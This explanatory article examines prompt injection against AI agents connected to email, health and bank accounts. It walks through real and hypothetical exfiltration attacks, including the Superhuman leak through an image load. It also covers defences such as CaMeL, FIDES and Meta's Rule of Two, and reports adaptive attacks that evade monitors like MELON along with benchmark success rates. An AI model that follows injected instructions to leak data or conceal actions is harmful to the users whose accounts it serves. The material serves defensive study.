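# Connecting AI agents to health, financial and email data while prompt injection remains unsolved

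## How hidden instructions can turn an assistant against its user

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools that can, for example, search a mailbox or send a message. AI companies now offer agents with connectors, which let them read from or act in a person's accounts on outside services such as Gmail, a patient portal or a bank. With this access, an agent can summarise a year of correspondence or explain test results, but it also reads text written by strangers, who can include instructions in it. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. No developer can yet guarantee that a model will resist every attempt.

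Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the unread emails is from an attacker. Part of the email tells the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address. The agent reads this text along with the rest of the mail and forwards the messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes almost exactly this risk for the agent in the company's Atlas browser, except that the attacker steals tax documents.

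OpenAI's case was hypothetical, but PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a similar attack on a commercial product, using flaws the security firm reported in December 2025. A tester asked the assistant in Superhuman, an email application, to summarize recent mail. A malicious message in the inbox led the assistant to send the contents of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the testers controlled. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The tester did not have to open the malicious message or click on anything. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of flaw and so has an interest in finding it, but Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the next working day. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that criminals have since sent phishing messages containing hidden instructions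 for AI assistants.

### Why a model can take an email for an order

Before the inbox agent answers, the software around the model assembles one long sequence of text, with the company's standing instructions first, then the user's request, then the emails. The model breaks this sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and predicts what should come next. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this leaves no instructions or data inside the model, only a next token to predict.

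Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give this a mathematical form. In the standard design the word "send" becomes the same list of numbers whether the user typed it or an attacker did, and no fixed tag records which. Now imagine the best possible guesser, who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the guesser's rate of error is

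½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It runs from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. Only at 1 does the error vanish. At the level of single words an overlap is certain, because commands and emails share a vocabulary. Deeper in the network, where the model has mixed each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not derive it. The assumption is plausible, given how long attacks have gone on working, but this part of the argument is only as strong as the assumption.

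Developers respond by teaching models which text to obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, compared the models of its day to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Providers now do this routinely, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), and ordinary training text reinforces this behavior because the operator's instructions in it are almost always carried out. Models therefore give more weight to their operator and user than to whatever their tools return.

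Models learn to give priority to text marked as privileged, but nothing in their machinery enforces this, and the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that a malicious email devised by outside researchers worked against ChatGPT half the time in testing. Attackers can also forge the labels that mark text as privileged, and the model's training then makes it more likely to obey them. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the distinction between commands and data into the model itself. It rotates the lists of numbers that represent words in data, so that a word in an email is represented differently from the same word in a command. Models built this way separate commands from data better in tests, but they still have to learn how to treat each one.

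### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language most programs use to read and change databases. A carelessly written website pastes the name a visitor types straight into an SQL command and sends it to the database. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and so read or delete other people's records.

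Parameterised queries reliably fix this flaw. The programmer sends the command first, with a gap where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The command is already fixed when the name arrives, so the database cannot treat the name as part of it, whatever the visitor typed. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rarely seen in websites.

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) conceded that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable fix for prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the first post saying that separate inputs would be extremely difficult,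 if not impossible, to build with the models then available.

Commands are hard to separate from content in natural language. SQL has a grammar that fixes what counts as a command, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no equivalent. If an email reads "please send me the contract by Friday", that sentence is only content when the user has asked the agent for a summary, but it is a request to act on when the user has asked the agent to deal with the morning's email. No parser could sort such sentences in advance, because their status depends on what the user wanted.

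David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to wait for a patch. He would rather they think of a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what a model can do when someone confuses it.

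Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance by supplying the details the agent passes to a tool. If an invoice lists a thief's account number, an agent that pays it sends the money to the thief, even though the invoice contains no hidden instructions.

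### Direct and indirect injection

The first attacks called prompt injection were direct, meaning that the attacker was the person typing. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Within days, members of the public used the same technique to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot issue absurd threats. Such attacks harm whoever runs the bot, mostly by embarrassing them.

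In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will later read on another person's behalf, without interacting with the assistant directly. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The email in the inbox example is also an indirect injection, as is every attack that turns a connected account against its owner.

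Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built on GPT-4. Web page text that human visitors could not see was enough to steer Bing Chat when it read the page. They also listed email as a way to deliver an attack. Few people had an email assistant with access to personal data at the time, but the researchers foresaw assistants that would read a message containing instructions, retrieve personal data and send mail accordingly. They also anticipated a worm, a malicious message that an email assistant would pass on to the user's contacts.

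Both kinds of prompt injection differ from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, for example by giving instructions for making a weapon. Willison has complained that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to ignore it because they think an embarrassing answer is the model vendor's problem.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions may do no damage if it has no data worth stealing or no way to send it out.

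An email account supplies all of them. It is full of private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. An agent that can send mail can also send that correspondence out from the same account. Removing its ability to send mail does not necessarily prevent leaks, because a request to load an image or open a link can also carry information to whoever runs the server. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, the Superhuman assistant sent no email. The data left when the user's browser tried to load an image that the assistant had put in its answer.

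A read-only bank feed, by contrast, gives the assistant private balances and transactions but almost no text written by strangers, apart from a few words in a payment reference, and no way to send data out. On its own, it supplies only the first part of the trifecta, access to private data. If the user then connects a mailbox or lets the same assistant browse the web, the bank data sits in the same stream of text as strangers' words, and the assistant has a way to send it out.

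PromptArmor also found a similar flaw in Grammarly, a writing tool from the same company, but its assistant appeared to process only the document on screen and the user's questions, so it seldom handled private and hostile text together. Superhuman Go was far more exposed because it reads web pages and connects to outside services. In one test, hostile text on a review site led it to leak figures from a connected Gmail account. A user who judges each connector separately can therefore approve several that look harmless but are dangerous together.

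OpenAI describes the risk similarly, but with two elements instead of three. An attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three capabilities. This is difficult with an email agent, since most of its job is reading strangers' messages and replying to them. Much of the work on safer designs involves trying to limit one of the three capabilities without removing it.

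### What "unsolved" means, and what can be done with the risk that remains

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C thinks it may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. Both mean that no known method guarantees a model will ignore every malicious instruction in what it reads, though a model could still ignore nearly all of them.

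An agent that resists 999 of every 1,000 malicious emails in a test is a great improvement on one that resists half, but the problem remains unsolved. Any test covers a finite set of attacks, while an instruction can be phrased in endless ways. Pant and colleagues use the same point to argue that no finite amount of training can certify a model against every attack. Attackers also choose how many messages to send. If one emails 100,000 inboxes, each handled by an agent with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the attacker will get the contents of about 100. This is why Willison dismisses products that advertise a 95 per cent detection rate, which he writes is a failing grade in web security. OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to scams against people, which nobody expects to abolish either, and on that view the aim is to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

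Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out four responses to a risk. Avoiding it means making sure the event cannot happen, which for the inbox agent means not offering the connector or blocking its access to mail from strangers. Reducing it (NIST says "mitigate") means making the event less likely or less harmful, for example by training the model or asking the user to confirm before anything is sent. Transferring it means sharing the consequences with someone else, typically an insurer, though NIST notes that some losses, such as the loss of customers' trust, cannot be transferred. Accepting it means going ahead and monitoring the risk.

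In practice, a company that launches an email agent first reduces the risk and then accepts what remains. Under NIST's definition, an organisation can accept a risk only if it falls within a tolerance the organisation has set. A company that launches without deciding how many leaked inboxes it could tolerate has not met that condition. David C similarly tells designers that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

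The standard vocabulary is an awkward fit for connected accounts because it assumes that an organisation is weighing dangers to itself. When a company launches an inbox agent, the emails at risk belong to someone else. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary AI framework that the agency is now revising, partly addresses this. It lists the same four responses and then recommends documenting the remaining risks to an AI system's buyers and users.

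## What system design can and cannot guarantee

Engineers can already build an agent that hidden instructions cannot trick into forwarding an inbox, but it does fewer of the things people want. A company that accepts the risk of prompt injection avoids that loss of function, and whether accepting the risk is reasonable depends largely on how big the loss would be.

There are two kinds of defence. The first lowers the chance that an attack works. Developers train a model on known attacks, scan incoming text with a classifier, or have a second model check each action before it runs. All of these rely on a model's judgment, so they make errors, at rates that vary widely in tests. OpenAI concedes that the scanners, which vendors sell as AI firewalls, usually miss fully developed attacks. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and the scanner often lacks the context needed to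 check it.

The second family of defences limits the damage from attacks that succeed. A developer can remove the tool that sends mail, make access read-only, block unknown links, or track where each piece of data came from. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so instructions in an email cannot override them. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that even a 1 per cent failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and work accounts, and that the limits therefore belong in code. Vardanyan founded a company that makes such an agent.

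The simplest designs restrict an agent the most. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that picks an action from the user's request and never sees the result. This keeps hostile text in the result from reaching the agent, but it also means the agent cannot summarise an inbox. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have both tried to design less restrictive systems, in which an agent can use untrusted text without letting that text control its actions.

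### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

When a user asks an agent to send Bob a note, a privileged model reads only that request. It writes a short program that fetches the user's messages, gets Bob's address from them and sends him the note. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get the address, it gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags the address with its source and who may read it, and never passes it to the privileged model. Before the note goes out, a policy (a small Python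 function) checks the tool, the recipient and the tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted a message telling assistants to send the whole channel to an outside address. The program already exists by the time any model reads the message, so the attacker cannot add a step to it. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, a fixed plan guarantees that an injection cannot add a call, but the injection can still make an answer wrong.

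A wrong answer from the quarantined model can still do harm. If the attacker gets it to return the attacker's address as Bob's, the program will send the note there. A policy can prevent this by blocking any recipient address taken from text that strangers can write. But it will also block Bob's real address when that comes from such text, because the tags record only where an address came from.

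The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, that developers have labelled their data sources correctly and written suitable policies, and that the interpreter tracks every tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted. CaMeL also marks a variable as secret only when a line that changes it runs. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not low, but it is unmarked and can leave the system. An attacker cannot write the program, so this leak occurs only if the user's request happens to produce a program with this kind of condition. Even so, the guarantee holds for a product only if its code matches the design.

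### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

Microsoft's system, FIDES, uses information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines data x with data y, the people who may read the result are

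R(x) ∩ R(y),

where R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x. If Ana, Ben and Cat may read one email, and Ben, Cat and Dev may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Cat. The summary is untrusted if either email is.

FIDES then applies two policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced that action. The second lets the agent send data only to people whom the data's label permits to read it. The second policy would not stop an attacker from triggering an email, but it limits who could receive private data in that email.

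With the first policy alone, an email agent couldn't send anything once its planner (the model that chooses the next step) had read a single message from a stranger, because everything the planner did after that would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts the message in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the contents to another tool unread, or ask a quarantined model to summarise them.

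Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, the planner needs to receive some signal of whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and show the planner only that answer. An attacker could control the answer, but a single bit is too little to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner.

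With suitable policies, FIDES guarantees that the agent will not copy private data to anyone the policies exclude. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because one that also covered such inferences would rule out nearly every outward action after the agent had read anything private.

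### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic planner without policies. With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack, according to the researchers, who reviewed and rejected three successes recorded by the benchmark's automatic scoring. The table shows the share of tasks each planner completed when not under attack.

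| Tasks | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four groups falls from 84 per cent without protection to 50 per cent with FIDES. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks, but that is in comparison with the basic planner under policy checks. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing its variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. But many tasks failed because the policies worked as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

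Garby and colleagues found a similar loss when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of runs with one model and 71 per cent with another. When the policies were on, it completed 37.5 per cent with either model, and no attack succeeded in any run that finished. The sample is small, but the direction agrees with Microsoft's results. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 75 per cent of runs using GPT-5.2 with its controls on, so the size of the loss depends partly on the design.

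The loss is greatest when an agent cannot know its steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that force them to change plans along the way, for instance because a website requires a login first. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of these tasks, although three completed more than half without it. These were older models, but the failure occurs because CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, so a better model alone may not help much. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, which suggests that AgentDojo understates the loss for an assistant told to deal with the morning's email.

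Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried to recover some of this flexibility for agents that click and type on a screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their planner writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner, and the agent keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can exploit those branches, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner and leads to a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that such tricks worked 89.5 per cent of the time against ordinary two-model designs. Limiting what each branch may do cut the success rate to zero and kept 97 per cent of the agent's usefulness, though the researchers built the benchmark themselves.

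These designs also run more slowly and take effort to set up. In the tests in *AttriGuard* (2026), another paper proposing a rival defence, CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an unprotected agent. CaMeL's planner needs documentation of each tool's output format before it sees any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats writing this documentation as a modest, one-time job.

### False answers and broad permissions

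Neither design stops an attacker from corrupting what the user reads. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing instructions to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model may follow these instructions, and the agent then delivers the empty summary without breaking any policy. Similarly, hostile text in a medical document could lead an assistant to leave out an abnormal result or recommend a bad treatment. The patient may be worse off than after a data leak, even though no private data leaves and no unauthorised tool runs. A stricter policy could block anything derived from untrusted text, but then the agent could not send anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

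The guarantees also weaken when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in text that an attacker can change. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's planner can approve the use of untrusted data in advance, and it had done so here because the task required it. Without that approval, Randori blocked the attack but could not complete the task. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers found the same case in their own tests and classified it as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

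*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. A user might specify the action and every detail, specify the action but leave the details to a document ("pay this bill"), or ask the agent to do whatever a message requires. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind of request, across a range of defences. Ma and colleagues note that typical requests leave something open, since people use agents largely to avoid specifying every detail.

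### Meta's Rule of Two in three cases

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks much less of developers than CaMeL or FIDES, because they only have to count what an agent can do. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
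- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers attacks that use an agent to delete files or make payments, even if no data leaks.

An email assistant that reads all incoming mail and sends replies has all three. Meta suggests ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, although an attacker who took over a friend's account would still get through. It could work without real data, which is useful only for testing. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This last option keeps most of what people want from an email assistant, but it relies on users, who may tire of checking. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving a message does not undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted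 route.

A read-only finance dashboard, like the bank feed described earlier, satisfies the rule as long as it cannot search the web or load outside links and images. Malicious text in a payment reference could still distort what the dashboard shows its user. If the assistant also saves memories, planted text could carry over into a later session that has more tools, and a rule that counts properties separately for each session would not catch this.

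Health records are harder to protect this way when the chat can use other plugins. The records supply private data, an email or web plugin brings in strangers' text, and almost any plugin can communicate externally. Even a web search can leak private data, because a query about a rare diagnosis reveals the diagnosis. A developer could keep health records in a separate session with no other plugins. Meta also describes a one-way switch, in which an agent browses first and loses the ability to communicate before it opens private data. Both arrangements prevent the assistant from reading a test result and then looking up current advice on it, though that is an obvious reason to connect the records.

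Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically". That claim is fair for an agent that truly lacks one of the three properties, but less fair for one that has all three and depends on human approval, because Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as a way the rule can fail. Meta also says that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

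### Designing for deception, and links that carry data out

OpenAI reached a similar position in March 2026, building on its comparison of prompt injection to social engineering, or scams against people. It asks designers to imagine a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will lie successfully, so the employer caps refunds and automatically flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would face. The comparison is useful for actions with a natural cap, such as refunds, but less so for medical records, where a single disclosure may be serious and nobody can reverse it.

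ChatGPT's link protection applies this thinking to data that leaves through a request for a link or image, as it did in the Superhuman attack. The web address itself can contain the stolen data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of reputable sites is not enough because many of them redirect visitors to other sites, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's.

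OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of addresses that are public on the web. If the address is in this index, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may share information from the conversation.

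The check covers only data in the address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Like FIDES, it leaves a narrow gap, because an agent's choice of which public pages to load could reveal something private. But it inconveniences users far less than CaMeL does, since most of the links people want an assistant to open are already public.

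### What Chrome and ChatGPT have adopted

Google has put some of these ideas into Chrome's browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired the agent's User Alignment Critic. This separate model sees a description of each proposed action, but no unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Unlike CaMeL's planner, which never reads untrusted text, Chrome's planner reads web pages, and Parker acknowledges that this makes it inherently vulnerable. Text on a hostile page cannot reach the critic directly, but the critic is still a model and can misjudge an action.

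Chrome's other limits are closer to the second family. Chrome restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, lets it open web addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, and asks the user before the agent visits sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites. The design has separate lists of sites the agent may read and sites it may act on, but the first version used a single list for both. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still presented the critic and the site restrictions as core protections in August 2026.

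ChatGPT's link check also belongs to the second family, but OpenAI says most of the data-theft attempts it knows of fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. OpenAI's guide for businesses recommends something close to FIDES's first policy, that untrusted content should never authorise a consequential action by itself. The guide leaves businesses to decide which data an agent may reach and when it needs approval. Both companies have therefore adopted the less demanding limits but still depend on a model's judgment for much of their remaining protection.

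Chrome's site restrictions also have a gap. They hide embedded frames from unrelated sites, but not text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the main page, because the browser treats that text as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers misattribute 58.7 per cent of third-party elements in this way. Iqbal's alternative records who wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that text in an advertisement cannot influence what the agent does with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8 per cent of attacks got past the planner, compared with 73.1 per cent for a conventional planner, and the isolation disrupted only 3.7 per cent of tasks. The attacks that got through could only prompt the user for consent.

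## How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

ChatGPT and Chrome's agent both still rely on a model to refuse many hidden instructions, so the remaining risk depends largely on how often the model fails to refuse. Measured failure rates vary widely, even for the same product. In September 2026, about one in 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in one test and more than half succeeded in another, where an older Claude model answered most of the requests in its place.

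These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want. Other figures give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. If a model resists 199 of every 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, attacks succeed in 0.5 per cent of attempts but in 100 per cent of scenarios.

### How testers build an injection test

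A test starts with an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. The tester inserts the attack text, runs the agent and checks what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

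Testers can use a fixed set of attack texts that worked on earlier models. This takes little effort, and every model faces the same attacks. AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers used to test FIDES and CaMeL, includes such a set. Testers can also use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack after seeing how the system responds. A public competition pays many people to do this at once, and their successful attacks can then become a new fixed set.

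### Why fixed tests lost their credibility

Many developers of defences used to report that fixed attacks had success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had results like these, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the leading developers have known about this problem since at least October 2025.

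The team's main automated attack runs in a loop. A language model proposes attack texts, the program scores how close each one came to the goal, and the model writes variations on the best. Another version also retrains the attacking model as it goes. More than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand in an online contest.

The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task, and Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive search. Three of the four detectors that scan text for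 attacks let through more than 90 per cent, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

MELON was probably the most ingenious of the 12 defences. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to instructions in the data. The search got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how it worked. When the attacker had that information, it wrote text that asked for the harmful action only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

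Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores, so the results show that working attacks exist but give little indication of what they would cost a criminal. Two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and none was a design like CaMeL or FIDES, whose main guarantees come from ordinary code and so depend less on test scores. But for any defence that relies on a model's judgment, a low attack success rate on a fixed test is now weak evidence of security. A low rate against automated search is better evidence but still incomplete, because on a subset of scenarios the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

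### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition in which people, rather than programs, attacked AI models. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, held it over three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

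Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, using about 12,000 attempts. Attacks on every model kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. The rates also count every exploratory attempt. Participants submitted only about 68,000 attempts for judging, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no trace of it. Concealment matters when the user could still undo the damage, but less when data has been stolen, because noticing the theft doesn't get the data back. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its headline success rate. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer met the remaining conditions only about 24 per cent of the time, so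 it took the action roughly four times as often as its headline success rate of 0.5 per cent suggests.

Attacks that succeeded against one model sometimes worked on others too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

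### Gray Swan's benchmark in 2026

Gray Swan has since built a fixed benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people devised in its competitions, choosing attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives results only for models that the contestants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to one model make it look worse than the others.

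Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 per cent of cases and against Claude Opus 5 in 4.8 per cent. Among the competitors in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 per cent, and most others fell between 24 and 53 per cent. The rate was reportedly 8.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out two days after Anthropic's, and 27.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures predate Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced an upgrade in November.

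Opus 5's system card in July gave a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate had more than doubled to 4.8 per cent by September because the set of tests changed, not because the model had become weaker. Anthropic had stopped reporting some older models that contestants had targeted, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison. If all scenarios count equally and the original 28 still averaged 2.0 per cent, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5 per cent.

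The comparison between companies is also uneven. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other companies' public services may have had such protections switched on, which would favour the competitors. However, Fable 5.1 did not answer every request itself. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving cyberattacks, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Fallbacks to older models accounted for 23 per cent of runs. They made little difference here, as one attack in 1,653 succeeded on fallback and four in 5,471 succeeded against Fable 5.1 directly.

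The results by type of task are encouraging for connectors. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 per cent of cases when it operated a screen, 0.3 per cent when it wrote code and 0.0 per cent when it used tools, the setting closest to a connected mailbox or patient portal. In the earlier competition, tool use had been the most vulnerable of these settings, with a success rate of 4.82 per cent across all models. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which nobody adapted to Fable 5.1.

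### Attackers trained on the test

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, making 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

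| Model, with thinking on | Shade, no probes | Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

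Opus 5 seemed far safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but did much worse against the second when neither model had probes. Only the attacker had changed. Probes sharply reduced most of the attack success rates, but the stronger attacker still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model.

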